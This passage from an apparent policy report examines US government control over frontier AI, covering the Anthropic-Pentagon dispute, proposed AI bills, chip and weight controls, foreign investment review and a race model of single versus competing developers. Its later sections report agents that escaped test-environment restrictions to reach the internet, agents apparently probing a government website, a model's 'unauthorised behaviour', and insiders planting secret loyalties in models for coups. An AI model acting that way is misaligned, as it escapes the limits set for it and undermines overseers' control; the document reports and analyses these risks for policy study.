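The Pentagon had a good point that the government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Changing suppliers would have settled the disagreement, and it is hard to see why unrelated agencies and contractors had to drop Anthropic too.

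The government later said it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound. Its evidence was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems, which the government has since backed away from. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

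The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to that designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

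On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that point, Anthropic had won against one designation, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems under the other.

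### Information, a standard and a penalty

The government knows far more about AI companies than the Navy knew about RCA. It tests models before release, and its testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But it learned of the bypass from Amazon's work, so early access doesn't guarantee that officials will find a problem first.

The public knows much less, because the government has published neither the framework nor the letter to Anthropic. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anyone has done this, but the current secrecy would make it hard to find out.

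The government mostly lacks a clear standard. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* begins with the most basic question, what makes a model "covered". In June, Commerce did not tell Anthropic how strong Fable 5's safeguards had to be. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, almost no developer could release a new model.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule was clearer, because Hegseth had put it in a memorandum that covered every contract for AI services. But the natural penalty for refusing a contract term is losing the contract, and the government went well beyond that.

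The government can impose much stronger penalties now than it could in the 1920s. RCA's critics waited thirteen years for a consent decree, while Commerce got two models withdrawn in an evening. Anthropic presented evidence that the Pentagon's designation could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more in cancelled contracts. Competition makes penalties easier to use, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers, whereas the Navy had tried to support rivals to RCA and failed.

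These penalties are a poor way to hold companies to account when the standard is unclear. A company that does not know what officials want from its safeguards may reasonably decide that it is safest not to annoy them. This could make it more careful about hacking, but also less willing to criticise the government. If the government also owned shares in the developers, holding back one company's model could affect the value of the government's stake in a rival.

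The administration can fairly argue that an emergency leaves no time to write detailed rules. If a model were helping attackers break into hospitals or power grids, officials would be right to stop it first and explain later. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This is a good case for a short emergency power, but it does not explain why Commerce still had not published its reasons after the emergency was over.

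### Who could block a release under a law?

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to replace the government's improvised approach with a statute. None was law as of 4 December 2026, when Transformer, an AI news publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order.

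| Route | Who could block a release | On what grounds | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | The Commerce Department, by letter; other officials, by request | National security, with no published criteria | Voluntary early access for the government |
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | The federal government | The model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
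| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | The federal government, by withholding approval | The model is dangerous | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The federal government | The model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody in government | None; evaluators can only recommend changes | Compulsory evaluation; published findings |

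The FRONTIER Act would give the government legal power to block models without setting in advance the safety level companies must reach. This would leave room to adapt as the technology changes, but it would not fully solve the problem Anthropic had in June.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model off the market until the government approved it. In June, by contrast, Fable 5 was on sale until Commerce intervened. Requiring approval first is safer if evaluators are competent and quick. If they are slow, the requirement would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. A hostile official could also hurt a company by doing nothing.

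The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to improve the government's information. Its resident evaluators would have a role like Admiral Bullard's at RCA's board meetings, but backed by law. The draft's one Republican backer may help its chances. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its new models.

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

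A practical reason for this caution is that CAISI would need more staff, money and secure computing power to do the job well, and an overstretched agency with a veto could hold up harmless models. Publishing the findings would also pressure a developer that ignored them. But OpenAI writes in the same document that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, yet its plan would leave each company to decide on its own releases. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, whereas none of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

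Anthropic asked for a stronger law than OpenAI did, even on the day it lost its two models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Any of these laws could still let the government steer companies informally. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would deny CAISI a veto but leave Commerce the export-control powers it used in June. Conner therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it relies on.

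## Would ownership limits and control of a key technology work for AI?

In 1919 the Navy wanted to keep foreigners from controlling the company that ran ocean radio, and to keep the best transmitter in American hands. A government could fairly easily limit foreign shareholders' votes in AI companies, but keeping the technology at home would be much harder, because much of a frontier model's value lies in information that a thief could copy in hours.

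### What there is to control

The alternator was unusually easy to control because only General Electric could build it, and Alexanderson thought the band it used had room for only about twelve first-class stations. No single technology plays an equivalent role in frontier AI.

| Asset | Nearest equivalent in 1919 | How foreigners could get it | How well a government could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
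| Chips | The alternator | Purchase, smuggling or their own production | Fairly well, with allies' help |
| Data centres | The high-power stations | Renting time in them | Well at home, if it knows who the customers are |
| Model weights | None | Theft, or download if the owner publishes them | Poorly against skilled spies; not at all after publication |
| Methods | Designs and patents | Research papers, hired staff, study of rival models | For months, perhaps longer |
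| Staff | Alexanderson and his engineers | Job offers | Poorly |

Chips are the most promising of these. Nvidia designs many of the most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. An export rule therefore only has to bind a few firms, but the US government needs cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands, whereas the Navy needed only General Electric's. Chips are also easier to lose track of than the large alternators would have been, because there were only twenty or so alternators and AI companies buy chips by the hundred thousand.

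Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so officials can find them easily. But a foreign company can rent computing time in one without moving any chips, so a government that wants to control access has to check the customers as well as the building.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive and take less than seven hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A company can restrict who handles its weights and how fast data leaves its network, but it may not notice a theft because the original stays in place.

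Some companies give away their models' weights. The American company Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a developer cannot recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards.

AI methods spread through research papers and job changes. A rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. RCA required its directors and officers to be American citizens, but under a similar rule for AI researchers, the companies would lose many of their staff. Citizens can leave as well, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

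### The bomb, encryption and the case for chips

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies, of which nuclear weapons and encryption are the most useful here. In 1946 Congress gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of the related technical information. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so even outright state ownership, with the secrecy of a weapons programme, preserved the American monopoly for only four years.

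Governments did better when they focused on things inspectors could find, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them.

Controls on encryption worked less well. For about two decades the US government classed encryption as a munition and restricted exports of strong versions. This probably slowed its spread, but determined foreign users got it anyway, and American software firms lost sales abroad. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting security flaws in 2023. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights, and that a monopoly of frontier AI may prove as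 unrealistic as the nuclear monopoly did.

The best reply is that AI still needs chips, which are physical and come from a few firms. Encryption was harder to control because academics had invented much of it in the open and it ran on ordinary computers. It is therefore a good comparison for open-weight models, but a weaker one for models whose developers keep the weights secret. Vermeer also accepts that nuclear-style controls might suit AI if it needs large resources and equipment that governments can monitor. Whether such controls would work therefore depends a lot on how quickly the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

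### How fast a lead decays

The central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that the computing needed to train a model of fixed capability falls sixfold each year. They first used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C the same, ln F must then fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing F by roughly six.

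A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would therefore take a sixth as many a year from now, and fewer than 5 × 10^23 three years from now. If a rival has 1/R of the computing the leader used, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the rival can match today's model after ln R / ln g years. The last column of the table uses R = 10.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing needed after one year | After two years | After three years | When a rival with a tenth of the computing matches today's model |
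|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/216 | 1.3 years |
| 50 times | 1/50 | 1/2,500 | 1/125,000 | 7 months |

The true rate could be almost anywhere in this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Ho and colleagues give 1 to 50 times, mainly because the three Llama families produce such different values of k. At a rate of 1, methods do not improve, and the rival never catches up without more chips.

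The calculation also leaves out a good deal:

- Chips get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 475 in three years.
- It assumes that the rival learns new methods as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would slow the rival down.
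- Distillation could speed the rival up, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data.
- They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they did not have enough data to check.
- The figures cover the final training run, so they exclude the experiments a company needs before it.

The leader also keeps improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, that is equivalent to 30 times more computing each year. A rival that always had a tenth of the leader's computing and knew the same methods would stay ln 10 / ln 30 years behind, or about eight months. Chip controls could therefore keep the leader ahead indefinitely, but they could not keep any particular capability exclusive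 for long.

Chip controls could preserve a lead in the number of AI copies a country can run for longer than a lead in model quality. If one country has ten times as many chips as another, it can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. More efficient software helps both countries and leaves that ratio unchanged. This lead would matter a lot if countries used AI mainly as a very large workforce, but much less if a single copy could help someone build a weapon.

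AI might also take over much of the research that makes training more efficient. Leads would shrink faster if the new methods leaked, but the leader's advantage could grow if it kept them secret. Suppose the leader and a rival start the year equally efficient and have the same number of chips. If the leader's efficiency improves twentyfold that year and the rival's improves sixfold, the leader will end the year with more than three times the rival's effective computing power.

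### The gap to Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so they give a rough idea of how long an American lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Other estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months.

The Commerce Department's CAISI (2026) produced the longest of these when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about two months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90 percent against 91 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on CAISI's own private software test, it scored 44 percent against 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private result is probably more informative.

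Hacking ability matters more for security than the average score, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it separately.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models and American ones | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models and closed ones | 4 months on average |
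| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models and closed ones, on hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed model | 93 days |

Raschka's figure probably understates the real lead because it counts only models that companies have released. Leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap could also widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that it might reach nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

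Still, efficiency gains alone cannot explain how fast Moonshot caught up. When it published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 64 days of progress would cut the computing needed to match a given model by only 27 percent. Moonshot probably had good methods of its own, more computing than a simple count of chips would suggest, or help from other companies' models.

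Kimi also shows how short the delay from controlling one model can be. AISI found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one. Anyone in the world could download Kimi less than five months after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5.

A five-month lead is still useful. Software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools, and AISI treats the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards. But the alternator served RCA for several years before short waves replaced it, while an AI lead of this length would need renewing with almost every model. Marconi was also the one obvious rival to shut out, and AI has no equivalent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts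 America's three frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones.

### What a foreign-ownership limit can do

A limit on foreign shareholding addresses the narrower risk that a foreign owner might direct an American company. It can stop foreigners from electing directors and, with extra terms, from sitting on the board or receiving technical information that other shareholders do not get. Without a limit, a hostile owner could move the company's best researchers abroad or refuse to sell to the US government. A limit prevents this with little burden on anyone else.

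A limit on foreign ownership does not prevent theft, because a spy can steal a model without owning shares in its developer. Nor does it stop a competitor from opening an ordinary customer account and distilling the model's answers. American customers can misuse a model as easily as foreign ones can. A model that acts against its users' intentions will do so whoever owns the developer. The Navy did not have that last problem with the alternator, which did only what its operators set it to do.

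### Gulf money and its review

Foreign governments already own parts of the leading American AI companies. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX also has stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an earlier Anthropic round.

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May the company had published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, but the paper did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company. Anthropic's defenders could reply that frontier models are extremely expensive and that a small shareholder does not run the company. Both points are reasonable, but a company that expects to need more money from an investor may try not to offend it,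 even if the investor has no votes.

RCA's 20 percent limit probably would not have kept MGX out. Biddle describes Anthropic as worth nearly $1 trillion in June, so a fifth of it would have cost almost $200 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX's target for its total assets is a little over half that. The limit would matter only if foreign investors as a group held much more.

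The United States relies instead on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that examines deals one at a time. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review some smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These include investments that come with a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to private technical information. CFIUS can set conditions on a deal, suspend it, or recommend that the president block or undo it.

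Foreign investors must file in advance only when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business or, in some cases, when the business makes export-controlled technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The regulations set the threshold for a substantial interest at 25 percent of the votes, so a government fund with a small stake in an AI developer would usually fall below it. CFIUS can still review such a deal without a filing. The law firm Kirkland (2026) expects CFIUS to pay particular attention to advanced chips and data centres.

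CFIUS handled 347 transactions in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). US policy is to stay open to foreign investment while guarding against security threats. In 2026 the Treasury proposed a programme that may speed up reviews for investors it already knows. There seems to be no public CFIUS decision on any of the Gulf funds' stakes in AI developers, but CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it may have reviewed them.

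Case-by-case review suits AI better than RCA's limit in most ways. It applies to every company, and it lets officials address access to technology as well as votes. But outsiders cannot tell what conditions MGX accepted, if any. Congress could add a fixed limit on foreign votes, as it did for radio in 1927, and require AI companies to publish how much of their voting stock foreign governments hold.

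## Would one champion make frontier AI safer than several rivals?

An American company might rush out a dangerous model because it feared that another American company was about to release one, and limits on foreign shareholders would not prevent this. A single champion would have no domestic rival to fear, so it would have one less reason to cut safety work. But the government could get much of that benefit by holding several companies to the same rules, and a single champion would be harder to check and easier for a few people to misuse.

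### The case for one

A company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to one that does not. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety policy that it might change its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without similar ones. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", but the policy still meant that one careless company could lower the standard at another.

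A champion might also be harder to steal from, because several companies hold models of similar ability and a thief needs to get into only one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But the project would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. Forethought therefore thinks that merging the projects would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying. The government could also require strong security at several companies, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail.

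Inspection would be simpler too, because skilled inspectors would have only one company's systems to learn. But rival companies can also let inspectors in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Inspectors who have worked at more than one developer can also compare developers, which nobody could do with a single champion.

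### A model of the race

The argument about pressure is the most important of these, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

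A reckless team can therefore beat a more skilled one. If a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is −0.1. A team with a capability of 0.6 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.1 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

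Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut as well. Both stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, because a team that cut to 0.4 alone would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. At that level, each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had chosen complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

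The general result comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The team also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams makes it worse because precautions only benefit a team if it wins, and each team becomes less likely to win.

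Armstrong and colleagues also analyse teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. The last two columns of the table use their formulas for that case.

| Teams | No team knows any capability; μ = 1, e = 1 | The same, with e = 0.5 | Each knows its own; μ = 1, e = 1 | Each knows its own; μ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 1.6% |
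| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% | 1.3% |

In the last column, more teams make the race safer. Skill matters so much there that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The table also shows that knowledge can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, it rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team learns its own capability. This is a reason for inspectors not to share everything they learn about one company with its rivals.

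### What drives the result

In the model, a single team has no one to race, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. This would be a strong argument for a champion if teams cut precautions only to beat rivals, as the model assumes. A real champion might also cut them to save money or to meet a deadline set by officials. It might also misjudge the risk, whereas the teams in the model always know exactly how risky their AI is.

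The model also assumes that any added safety reduces a team's chance of winning, but safety sometimes makes the product better. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Many customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

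Other precautions only slow a developer down, but the delay can be small. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a system OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The previous section's figures imply that a leading developer's effective computing grows about 30 times a year. At that rate, growth makes up for the extra 20 percent in ln 1.2 / ln 30 years, or about 20 days. If most useful precautions caused so little delay, capability would usually decide the race, as it does in the last column of the table. Some, such as abandoning a training run, cause much longer delays.

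Finally, the model assumes a single race with one winner and no regulator. Frontier companies release new systems every few months, so a company that loses one round can still win the next. In the worked example, a regulator that made both teams choose complete safety would also remove the risk, without merging them. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so both should welcome the rule if they trust the regulator to enforce it.

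### What rivals are good for

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that companies have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Nobody knows whether these effects outweigh the pressure to cut corners, but because of them, a fair comparison is between a champion and well-regulated competitors, not unregulated ones.

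In June 2026 officials learned of the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 from the work of researchers at Amazon, which also develops models. Outsiders who are not competitors find problems too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the evaluator Transluce had traced an attempted hack of an Education Department website to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Independent evaluators could still study a champion's models, but they would have no other frontier models to compare them with, and their staff would have only one frontier developer to learn from.

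A standard is also easier to set when one company has already met it. If one developer monitors its agents during training and another says this is impractical, officials can ask why. With a single champion, they would have to rely largely on the company's own account of what is possible. The Navy had this problem when RCA refused to sell tubes freely, because no other company could legally have shown that a more generous policy would work.

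The government would also depend on the company it was supposed to oversee. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other suppliers, which would have been much harder if Anthropic had been the only one. A government could threaten to suspend its champion's models, but if its own departments and armed forces relied on them, the company would know that a suspension would hurt the government too.

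A pure defence contractor must listen to the government because it has no other major customer. But a commercial champion would have millions of other customers, many of whom would complain to their representatives if the government switched the service off.

### Who would control the champion?

In the race model, success means that the AI does what the winning team wants, which may not be good for everyone else. Forethought mainly objects that a single project would give a small group too much power. The project would have more resources than any of the separate companies, and it would probably work more closely with the president. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors.

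Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a few people could use such power to take over a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. If AI systems do those people's work, a leader may no longer need their consent. The report describes three routes:

- The head of a government or company could deploy AI workers and weapons that are openly loyal to that person rather than to the law.
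- Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models would keep as other organisations, including the armed forces, adopted them.
- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack at a level nobody else could match.

A single champion would make the third route much easier, since no other domestic company would have a comparable model. It would also make a secret loyalty more dangerous, because everyone would be using the same models and fewer outside experts could detect the tampering. The first route depends less on the number of companies. A president who controlled the army's AI systems could misuse them whether they came from one supplier or three, although other developers might be able to help those who resisted.

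Having a single developer could also reduce some risks. Only one chief executive, rather than three, would be in a position to plant a secret loyalty in a company's models, and inspectors could watch one company more closely than three. This is a reasonable argument for a champion if the inspectors are independent of both the company and the president. But a president who wanted to misuse the champion could try to replace the inspectors first.

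Forethought suggests ways to limit a single project's power. For example, the project could only train and test models, and let many private companies adapt them and sell access. But these limits would only be policy, and a government or a champion could abandon them once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its models. Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power in this way, though it is very uncertain and calls its paper a rough research note. Forethought also published the report on coups, so the two assessments are not independent.

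The risk of a coup is hard to weigh against the risk of an accident. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very likely to escape human control may accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk. Forethought's judgement rests partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which it acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates.

### The race with China

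A champion would end the race between American companies, but not the one with China. In the formula above, suppose three American teams and one Chinese team start with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, and no team knows any capability. The chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 4), or 50 percent. If the Americans merge, there are two teams and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger makes the two countries so hostile that e rises to 1, the risk is 1 − 1/(1 × 2), which is 50 percent again. The risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the number of teams doesn't reduce it if enmity doubles.

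Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give reasons to expect such hostility over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters of an American race to build it, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that a well-informed China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might make its nuclear deterrent useless. China might then attack American data centres before the project was finished. The United States could also lose control of the system, or keep control and lose its democracy to whoever ran it.

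They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 6 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than one-third. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than restraint by both. If racing alone were worth 12, for example, racing would be better whatever the other side did.

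So the argument depends on whether winning alone would be worse than restraint by both. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that it would be worse for the country as a whole. But a leader might disagree if they expected to control the winning system personally or thought the risk of losing control was small.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is about a crash programme to build superintelligence. A commercial champion need not be one, but China might not believe that. They think countries could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. If a champion trained its strongest models partly to sell them to businesses, it would be harder to tell whether it was a civilian project. Washington's language would not reassure China either. In 2024, a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation,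 according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

The other side replies that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country seven months ahead could pause for three months at the most dangerous stage and still be four months ahead, while a country only just ahead would lose its lead. Forethought accepts this argument. Pooling the American companies' chips might therefore reduce racing later by speeding up American work now.

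But the gain from pooling chips looks modest. If three equal companies merged, the champion would have three times the computing power of each. At the growth rate used above, that is a one-time gain of ln 3 / ln 30 years, or just under four months. If China merged two equal developers in response, it would gain about two and a half months, so the American lead would grow by only about six weeks, and delays from bureaucracy could cancel that out. Forethought also worries that China would try harder to steal models or slow the Americans down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan.

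A lead also gives a country time for caution only if its leaders are willing to let the lead shrink. In September 2026, with US labs facing calls to slow down, President Trump refused to put "brakes" on them, saying the United States was "leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". He treated the lead as something to protect, which is what Forethought feared might happen with a project founded to beat China. But Condon reports that in the same week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That falls far short of mutual restraint, but it suggests that a limited agreement is possible before one country has won.

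### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that OpenAI paused because an agent assigned to retrieve information found a gap in its test environment's restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

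OpenAI's rivals kept training, but Anthropic cut back. The same article reports that it had suspended non-essential training after escapes of its own, paused setting up some training environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. In August, during an earlier OpenAI slowdown, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down.

The September pause is good evidence that a company may stop even while others continue. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks over the summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must now pause a training run immediately if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI adopted this procedure while competing with other American developers.

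The September pause is much weaker evidence that competition leaves enough room for caution. It lasted 11 days, in which a rival that kept going would have increased its effective computing by about 11 percent at the growth rate used above. OpenAI lost more than that because it decided not to restart the affected training run, but it did not have to accept falling months behind. It also stopped after an agent had got out, so the pause gives little evidence about whether it would give up progress to guard against a problem that had not yet happened.

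OpenAI's motives are hard to separate as well. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) reported that experts doubted the company would give its rivals time and suspected a publicity motive. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. If the pause freed chips to serve customers, OpenAI may have given up less than it appeared to. But the company also threw away a training run and delayed a new model, which is a lot to sacrifice for publicity.

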